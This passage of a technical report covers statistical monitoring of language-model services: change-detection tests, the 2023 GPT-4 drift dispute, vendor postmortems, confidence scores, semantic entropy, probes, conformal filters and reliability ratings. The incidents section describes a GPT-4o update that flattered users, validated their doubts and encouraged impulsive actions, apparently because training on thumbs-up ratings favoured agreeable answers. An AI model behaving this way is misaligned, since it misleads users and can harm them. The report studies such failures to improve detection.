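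Each check uses five prompts on which the model is nearly tied between two tokens, and sends each prompt three times. If both tokens are equally likely, a given prompt returns the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. All five prompts give such repeated answers in only about one check in a thousand. After a change that breaks every tie, all five would give them in every check.

Over 23 days, monitoring detected eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

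All these tests detect change, whether for better or worse. An upgrade or a fault will set them off, and a new graphics card may too. They are best used as an inexpensive way to decide when to run a graded test. They also miss faults outside the endpoint, such as an outdated document in the operator's collection.

### Comparing samples of live traffic

Dolin and colleagues treat monitoring as a series of two-sample tests, each comparing data from before release with data from use. The operator can test for a shift in inputs without grading anything, by turning each request into a list of numbers that represents its content and measuring the distance between the old and new samples. Randomly shuffling requests between the two samples and measuring again shows how large a distance chance could produce.

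With enough traffic, this test flags trivial shifts. If an operator compares two samples of 100,000 requests each, and one topic's share has grown from 10.0% to 10.5%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have no practical effect on reliability.

The test for worse performance therefore includes a margin, τ, which is the largest fall the operator will tolerate:

alarm if the evidence shows that old performance − new performance > τ

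Suppose the operator tolerates a rise of one percentage point in the failure rate. Experts find 40 failures in 2,000 outputs from before release and 80 in 2,000 recent ones. The rise is two points with a standard error of 0.54, so it exceeds the tolerated rise by nearly 1.9 standard errors. If the true rise were exactly one point, chance would produce a measured rise at least this large about 3% of the time. A simpler version checks only whether current performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, which suits a legal or contractual requirement.

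### Checking as often as one likes

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one look at the data. An operator who runs it on fresh data every day for a month has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this problem, so the operator can check after every output and stop at any time.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a method called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system has got worse. To test for a rise from 2% to 4%, the gambler's money doubles after each failure (0.04 / 0.02) and shrinks by about 2% after each acceptable output (0.96 / 0.98). If the true failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is:

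0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 1

If the system has not got worse, the bet is fair, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An operator who sounds the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) reduces the number of expert grades that such a test needs. It starts with a model's predictions for a whole pool of prompts and has experts grade a few, choosing some more often than others. Each grade gives an estimate:

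estimate = average prediction + (grade − prediction) / relative chance of being chosen

Suppose the model predicts a 3% failure rate on average. An output with a predicted 10% chance of failure is twice as likely as average to go to an expert. If the expert finds a failure, the estimate is 0.03 + 0.9 / 2 = 0.48. If not, it is 0.03 − 0.1 / 2 = −0.02. Individual estimates vary widely, but they are right on average even if the predictions are poor. The gambler bets on them in the same way.

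Betting from a single starting stake works well for a decision about one update, but less well for monitoring that never ends. During a long good period the gambler loses nearly everything, and if the system then gets worse, the gambler has to win it all back before the alarm sounds.

### A worked example: from 2% to 4%

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, removes that drawback by never letting the running total fall below zero. It adds the logarithms of the gambler's multipliers:

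new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x)

Here x is ln(0.04 / 0.02) = 0.693 for a failure and ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.021 for a success. About 34 successes cancel one failure. At a 2% failure rate, failures come about once every 50 outputs, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 4% they come about once every 25 and the total climbs. Its average rise per output is:

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.021 ≈ 0.0079

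The operator sounds the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), a threshold of ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ outputs between false alarms. To average at most one false alarm per 10,000 graded outputs, the operator sets the threshold at ln(10,000) = 9.21. Dividing 9.21 by 0.0079 gives a delay of roughly 1,200 graded outputs, during which the system would fail nearly 50 times.

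A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The last two columns of the table assume that reviewers grade 700 outputs a day, as T-Tech's did.

| Threshold | Guaranteed average between false alarms | Average delay | False alarms, at most one per | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1,000 outputs | 870 outputs | 1.4 days | 1.2 |
| 9.2 | 10,000 | 1,160 | 2 weeks | 1.7 |
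| 11.5 | 100,000 | 1,450 | 5 months | 2.1 |
| 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 4 years | 2.5 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 290 outputs to the delay, so a high threshold is usually worth the extra delay. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that no method with the same false-alarm rate as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proof assumes that the operator knows both failure rates.

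The guarantee is also very conservative for these rates. By direct calculation, a threshold of 9.21 gives a true average of around two million outputs between false alarms. A threshold of about 4 would give roughly one false alarm per 10,000 outputs and would detect the rise after about 400. Operators should therefore simulate their own case before choosing a threshold.

The size of the change affects detection time more than the threshold does. With the same settings, a jump to 10% would take about 180 outputs to detect, and a rise to 3% about 4,500. Rare failures also take longer to detect. If the assistant's critical errors doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%, a CUSUM designed for that change would need about 3,400 graded conversations, or five days of reviewing at T-Tech's rate.

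CUSUM also needs a good baseline. If experts find 20 failures in 1,000 outputs, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be 3%. In that case, a CUSUM set for 2% would raise a false alarm after about 4,500 outputs on average. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. When a judge model grades the outputs, the operator also has to keep the judge fixed, because an update to it will look like a change in the assistant.

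### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on fixed prompts. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer to these questions had shrunk from 638 characters to about four.

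*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that all 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. The critics' own test on 500 composite numbers suggested that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". If so, the model's usual guess had changed, but it had not lost any ability. The critics also noted that the study had marked code as a failure if the model added text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

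The drop from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from the revised study, which uses equal numbers of primes and composites. This answers part of the criticism, but more than half of the composites in the study's range are even and so easy to recognise, whereas the critics used only composites with no small factors. The March version probably recognised the easy composites and guessed on the rest.

The critics accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. For example, software that automatically runs code written by a model will break if the model starts adding text around the code. The dispute shows that fixed prompts can mislead. When every correct answer is "yes", a small change in how a model tends to answer can look like a collapse in ability. The study also compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered openly, so it does not show a secret change to a single version.

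### Seven faults and how long they lasted

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed accounts of their own products getting worse.

| Product and fault | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: excessive flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
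| Claude: likeliest word sometimes dropped | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 10–18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: strict word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had revealed the problem. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night and began fully restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

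OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI suspects that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. No statistical test on those ratings would have caught the fault, because they were improving as the model got worse.

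The faults in Claude in 2025 were harder to find. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% for an hour on 31 August. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August.

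An overall failure rate can hide such a fault, just as average accuracy can hide a problem at one hospital. If correctly routed requests fail 2% of the time and misdirected ones fail 20% of the time, misdirecting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only to 2.14%, and misdirecting 16% raises it to 4.9%. An operator that recorded a separate failure rate for each type of server could have seen the tenfold difference much sooner.

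Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. Its tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, a programming tool built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could immediately confirm that the model service was unaffected. Monitoring that service more closely would therefore not have helped. Users noticed the faults, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

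The first fault was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, although its tests showed slightly lower quality, and reversed the decision after complaints. The second was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. It passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

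In all these cases, users' reactions revealed a problem that the company's tests had missed. That may partly reflect which cases become public, since companies have little reason to write about faults they catch before release, and nobody reports faults that go unnoticed. Even so, two well-funded developers with large sets of tests took between a few days and a month to fix faults in their main products. A smaller company that only rents a model would probably do worse.

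### The case for formal tests, and their limits

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring of medical AI should have stated error rates, meaning a known chance of a false alarm and a known chance of missing a decline of a given size. They would test first for a shift in the data, then for worse performance, and then search for the patients most affected. Doctors would concentrate their grading on those patients. The decision to investigate would then depend less on someone's impression that the tool had got worse, which is roughly what Anthropic had to rely on in August 2025.

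They prefer this to a system that retrains itself continually. Such a system needs a steady supply of correct answers, may learn from random noise, and never stays the same long enough for an auditor to examine it. They also consider methods that estimate the probability of a change directly, but these depend on prior beliefs that hospitals can rarely justify.

The proposed method still needs some correct answers, and the alarm is delayed if they arrive late. If a tool predicts which patients will return to hospital within 90 days, a CUSUM that needs two days of graded cases would sound its alarm about three months after the tool got worse. A hospital could use readmission within 30 days as an early substitute, as long as the two outcomes remain correlated.

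The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent. But one faulty scanner or outdated document can cause a burst of failures. In the CUSUM example, reaching the threshold of 9.21 takes at least 14 failures. If failures arrive in groups of five, three groups close together are enough, so false alarms become much more common than the formula allows. Dolin and colleagues leave dependence over time to future work.

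An operator may also want separate alarms for many topics, customer groups and types of failure. With 200 tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten will give a false alarm in each round. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the share of false alarms across many tests. With CUSUM, the operator can raise the thresholds. Running 100 monitors with the same total number of false alarms as one monitor adds 4.6 to each threshold and about 580 graded outputs to each detection delay.

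Decline is harder to detect in small groups. Suppose reviewers grade 700 outputs a day and 1% come from customers with an unusual type of account. At seven a day, collecting 1,160 graded outputs takes about five and a half months. With the higher threshold for 100 monitors, it takes over eight months. The operator can shorten this by grading more of that group's outputs, but only if the group produces enough of them.

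## Estimating the reliability of each answer as it is produced

Even a well-tuned alarm usually needs hundreds of graded outputs to detect that a system has got worse, so it doesn't help a customer decide whether to believe a single answer. The most literal kind of real-time rating would be a score attached to each answer before anyone relies on it.

Such a score is an estimate of the chance that an answer is right, not a measured rate, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It can be checked only across a group of answers. About 90% of the answers that score 90% should be right, and someone has to grade a sample to find out whether they are. An operator with reliable scores could average them to estimate its overall failure rate, but the average would miss any fault that the scores miss, such as an outdated bonus amount.

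### A calibrated score can be useless

Suppose an assistant gets 97% of its answers right and labels every one "97% likely to be correct". The score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, so the customer can't use it to decide which answers to check.

A similar score serves as the baseline in a real test. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and always claims 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The guesser's expected Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is:

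0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Lower is better, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

A score can also discriminate fairly well between right and wrong answers when its values are far from the actual accuracy. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a score calculated from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC is the usual measure of discrimination, and this value means that the right answer scored higher in 71% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Yet the gap between the score and actual accuracy averaged 74 percentage points. An operator can correct such a score by checking it against graded answers. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 20% of the time, the operator can display 20% instead. No conversion helps if right and wrong answers get the same scores.

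### What a filter does to the error rate

Operators can use a score as a filter, sending out the answers above a threshold and holding back the rest. Suppose 3% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and the filter has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In every thousand answers, it then holds back 24 of the 30 wrong ones and 97 of the 970 right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
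| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Sent out | 6 | 873 | 879 |

The error rate among the answers sent out falls from 3% to about 0.7%. Reviewers who read the flagged answers find an error in one out of five, compared with one in 33 when they choose answers at random. But the assistant withholds or delays 12% of its answers, and four in five of those are correct. If only 0.3% of answers were wrong, the same filter would flag almost as many, and only about one in 43 flagged answers would be wrong.

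Withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users, so a fair test of a monitor compares it with random withholding. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes this comparison for a monitor that made an agent abstain after repeated tool errors, or when its answer contained a number that none of its tools had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of tasks and cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Abstaining at random on as many tasks would have cut it to 37.1%, so only about four of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which tasks to abstain on.

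### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Several methods can score the reliability of an answer. *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, published by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, groups them by how much access to the model they need. An operator that rents its model doesn't have enough access to use all of them.

| Source of the score | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
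|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the supplier | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Ordinary use | A few words |
| Agreement between samples | Ordinary use | Several more answers, and comparing them |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internal workings | Almost none after training |
| Check against sources | Relevant documents | Retrieval, and a check of each claim |

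Token probabilities are a natural place to start because the model already calculates them. However, they measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the answer is correct. A model may give a true sentence a low probability because it could have phrased the same fact in many other ways.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested confidence scores on long outputs from more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used tasks such as matrix multiplication, where every part of the output has one right value, so they needed no judge model. Token probabilities beat stated confidence at both calibration and discrimination. But within a single output, the AUROC for separating right parts from wrong ones was only 0.45 to 0.7 for many models. A score could often separate an easy matrix from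 a hard one without showing which numbers in the hard one were wrong. Similarly, a single score for a long medical answer would not show the reader which parts were wrong.

Amit and colleagues compared matched pairs of models and found that reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 78% in relative terms but lowered AUROC by 23%, meaning the models' scores became less informative. They scored only the final answer, which may explain part of the fall, because by then the model usually gives one answer a high probability whether or not it is right. Their tasks are artificial, and the ranking of scoring methods carried over fairly well to competition mathematics but poorly to a broad test of knowledge.

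Asking the model for its confidence is possible with any service. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Newer models may do better. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it needs a baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and claiming 82.7% confidence on every question would have given it a score of 0.143. Its stated confidence therefore gave some information about which answers were wrong. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for claiming 70.5% on every question. The volunteer was apparently better than the model at recognizing doubtful answers, although one person is a very small sample.

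Stated confidence is less useful for agents that work through many steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run.

Accurate confidence scores for each step are not enough to calculate the chance that a whole run succeeds, because that chance also depends on how failures at different steps are related. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with an accurate confidence score of 90%. If the steps fail independently, 35% of runs succeed. If failures always occur together, 90% succeed, and if every run contains exactly one failed step, none do. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps are related in practice,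 so multiplying the scores together would give the wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

A model that lacks a fact often gives different answers when someone repeats the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) scores this variation by comparing the answers' meanings instead of their wording.

Their program first samples ten answers to the same question. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the program calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

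semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is the mutation KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes gives G12D instead. If seven of ten answers give G12C in various wordings and three give G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A method that compared exact wording might treat the seven correct answers as seven different ones.

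Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. The models were much weaker than today's, and most answers were a single sentence.

To check a longer answer, the program splits the text into factual claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. It then samples three new answers to each question and compares them with the original claim. A reply with 20 claims needs at least 60 extra answers, so checking every reply this way would be slow and take a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation, in which a small classifier predicts the semantic entropy from the model's internal activations without extra samples.

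### Errors that repeat

The strongest objection to measuring agreement is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy's AUROC for distinguishing these errors from correct answers was 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For errors that varied between samples, it was 0.82 to 0.92.

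Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern continues, a growing share of the errors in better models will be ones that repeated sampling can't find. Scores based on token probabilities, self-assessment and internal activations were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors, though the performance of most fell less than that of semantic entropy.

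A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model and combined classifiers trained on both models' activations. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the classifiers were trained on a different set of questions. A second model won't help with a misconception that both models learned from the same web pages.

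False claims can look more certain as a long answer goes on. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first fabricated claim in a run with the later ones. In models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later fabrications, which were almost four times as common. This is plausibly because the model keeps what it writes consistent with the first false claim. After giving someone the wrong profession in a biography, for example, it may invent a career to match. The comparison covers only false claims, so it shows that semantic entropy becomes a weaker warning signal, but not how often a detector would miss false claims.

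### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model writes, it calculates large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether the current words are false. The probe runs alongside the model and can flag a mistake before the sentence ends.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. They had Claude search the web to label such details in about 25,000 answers from several models. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct details, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

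That is close to the filter in the worked example, but it applies to each detail instead of each answer. If an answer contains 20 correct details and false alarms are independent, the probe has an 88% chance of flagging at least one. An operator that withheld every flagged answer would therefore withhold most long answers. Highlighting the flagged details would be more practical, if readers look them up.

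Obeso and colleagues also had models stop and decline to answer when the probe's score got too high. On a set of hard factual questions, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones, and they conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for practical use. Errors in the labels, which Claude produced, limit how well they can train or measure a probe. When they planted errors in text based on Wikipedia, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes can also miss false statements about real things, such as a claim that a scientist received a prize that went to someone else.

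### Checks against retrieved sources

A check against sources uses evidence from outside the model, so it can catch an error that the model repeats every time. The check splits an answer into claims and tests whether the retrieved text supports each one. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained for this purpose with general language models that scored each claim. On biographies, the small models did as well or better. The researchers estimate that the smallest needed about a thirtieth as much computation as gpt-oss-20b for the same length of text, although they describe the overall saving as more than a hundredfold.

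Their experiments assumed that the program always retrieves a document with the right answer in it. In practice, a search may return nothing useful or an outdated document. An answer based on the superseded maintenance procedure that Pan and colleagues describe would pass this check, because it agrees with its source. The score estimates only whether the source supports the claim, so the operator has to make sure the source is right.

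### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn almost any score into a filter with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a target, such as a 90% chance that everything left in an answer is true, and the method finds a threshold that meets it.

Suppose experts grade every claim in the answers to 99 questions. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. It sorts these 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. When a new question arrives, the program deletes every claim in the answer that scores at or below that threshold.

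The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among theirs. The 90th-lowest of the old thresholds therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough. In general, for n graded questions and an allowed error rate α, the threshold to use is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 graded questions, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999.

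The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the filter then deletes far too much. If false claims often score higher than true ones, the only safe threshold removes nearly everything. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers.

It is also an average over all questions and, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes, may not hold for each topic. If 80% of customers ask about bonus amounts and 20% about eligibility, the filter could meet a 90% target when 95% of its answers about amounts but only 70% of its answers about eligibility are free of errors.

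The most fragile assumption is that new questions and answers resemble the graded ones. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, the results could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had the same effect. Adding similar false claims to the graded set brought the results back to the target but left many more answers empty.

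Even a change in settings can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports tests of eight small models on the same questions, with changes to either the randomness of sampling or the precision of the model's weights. Tests under the original settings substantially overstated reliability under the new ones. A supplier that stores a model's weights less precisely without telling its customers could therefore invalidate their guarantees.

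### Unfamiliar inputs and human operators

Trained classifiers have a similar weakness. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The loss isn't inevitable, since their best probe did just as well on medical questions it had not seen in training. But an operator can't know in advance which new inputs will make a probe less accurate, and its scores matter most when conditions change.

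Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose treating unfamiliar inputs as a warning. One layer of their framework places a detector on each of the agent's input streams to flag inputs unlike the agent's training data. A flag activates a transparency layer, which shows a human operator how the agent is handling the input. The operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or starts a conservative fallback.

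Their example is an agent that watches for leaks while liquid hydrogen fuel is being loaded. A detector flags an unfamiliar pressure reading. The operator reads the agent's written reasoning, sees that it has recognised a possible early sign of a leak and begun a cautious response, and lets it continue. A simple alarm would have treated the agent's successful response as a failure.

The framework depends on two difficult technologies. Flehmig and colleagues say that many detectors react more to harmless changes in appearance than to changes that alter the right answer, so false alarms are common. In the hydrogen example, the operator also relies on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Because operators need time to think, the framework is unsuitable for split-second decisions. It is presented as a blueprint and has not been extensively tested.

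Detecting unfamiliar inputs also misses many ordinary mistakes. To isolate the problems that new conditions cause, Flehmig and colleagues assume that the agent was perfectly reliable before release, which they admit is unrealistic. Real language models also get familiar questions wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs is not designed to flag those errors.

### Switching to a simpler fallback

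Control engineers have long used automatic fallbacks. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. If the machine approaches a dangerous state, a monitor switches to a simpler, thoroughly tested controller. The monitor has to switch early enough for the simpler controller to recover. Safety then depends mainly on the monitor and the simpler controller, so engineers can use a complex controller that they can't fully verify.

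A customer-service assistant could fall back on a fixed reply, a database lookup or a human. The fallback has to be right more often than the answers it replaces, and in the worked filter about 80% of the flagged answers (97 of 121) were already right. A fallback that is right 99% of the time on those questions would reduce the overall error rate from 3% to about 0.7%. One that is right 90% of the time would reduce it only to 1.8%, and one that is right less than 80% of the time would increase it. Flagged questions are often the hard ones, so the fallback's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on flagged ones.

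Agents that take actions are harder to replace midway through a task. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, stopping it leaves the customer without a seat. The monitor would have to intervene before the cancellation, or the fallback would have to be able to book the new flight.

The monitor can combine confidence scores with formal rules that it checks while the system runs. These rules work even when the model gives a wrong answer a high confidence score. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests that regulators may require systems that combine the two.

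### How people respond to a displayed score

Showing users the score takes less work than building a fallback, but it leaves them to decide what to do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which displayed confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A customer who sees "80%" doesn't know whether this answer is one of the wrong 20%. They can only act on the number by checking the answer or choosing another source.

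Other signals have mixed effects. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), several studies found that expressing uncertainty can make people rely less on AI, and one found that people respond more to whether answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. People may therefore trust self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

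People may also change their opinion of a system without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a research tool that showed 26 participants the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer. Participants trusted the AI less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they did not significantly change how much they relied on it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

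Whether a reassuring label does harm depends on how carefully people would otherwise check. Suppose the filter in the worked example marks its 879 unflagged answers as "verified", the operator corrects every flagged error, and users stop checking the rest. They would then miss six errors in every thousand answers. Users who would have caught only a third of the original 30 errors on their own would have missed 20, so they are better off. Experts who would have caught 90% would have missed only three, so the label doubles the number of errors they miss.

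## How a continuously updated reliability rating could be built and misread

A shop choosing between two customer-service products needs a published figure for each product rather than scores for single answers. It also needs enough detail to tell what each figure covers and whether it still applies.

### What the rater has to publish

Researchers often leave out details that a buyer would need. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on AI agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of test averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the software environment. One person did all the scoring, so the exact figures could change with another scorer. Ghaderi did the audit because papers often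 give different results for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers can't tell why.

The table shows what a rater could publish about an invented refund agent.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 4.2, with the exact model version, instructions, documents, tools, filters and reasoning setting |
| Use | Refund questions in English on the shop's website; the agent can pay up to $200 without human approval |
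| Failure | A wrong statement about a refund, a wrong payment, or refusal of a valid claim |
| Serious failure | A payment to the wrong person, or disclosure of another customer's data |
| Exposure | 500 conversations that the rater picked at random from November's 60,000 |
| Result | 10 failures (2.0%), 95% interval 1.1% to 3.6%; no serious failures |
| Date and expiry | Issued 1 December; lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the shop changes the system |
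| Rater | A testing firm, paid by the shop |

The entry for use includes the $200 limit because the same failure rate matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

The definition of failure also needs a rule for conflicts between requirements. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, treats compliance with regulations and with the deployer's requirements as part of an agent's function, and puts regulations first. Under that rule, the refund agent fails if it correctly applies a shop policy that breaks consumer law.

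Finding no serious failures in 500 conversations shows, by the 3/p rule, only that the serious-failure rate is below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At 60,000 conversations a month, there could still be up to 360 serious failures. The shop would have to search all its payment records for them, and the rater should publish the number it finds separately.

### Why a rival at 3% can't be ranked below it

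The interval contains every true failure rate p for which ten failures in 500 would be unsurprising, meaning that the measured 2% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

|0.02 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 500)

Solving for p gives 1.1% and 3.6%, the limits of the Wilson interval. This interval accounts only for chance in picking the conversations, so grading mistakes would add to the uncertainty.

Suppose a rival agent fails in 15 of 500 conversations, or 3%. Its interval runs from 1.8% to 4.9%. The two agents differ by one percentage point, with a standard error of about one point. Two equally reliable agents would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure rates of 2% and 3%, the rater would need about 3,800 graded conversations from each agent.

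League tables make the problem worse. If ten agents all had a true failure rate of 2.5% and the rater graded 500 conversations from each, the top-ranked agent would typically show a failure rate of about 1.5% and the bottom-ranked one about 3.6%. Buyers would wrongly think that the bottom-ranked agent failed more than twice as often as the top-ranked one. A rater could avoid this by listing products as tied unless the evidence shows that their failure rates differ.

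### Grades and a rule for downgrading

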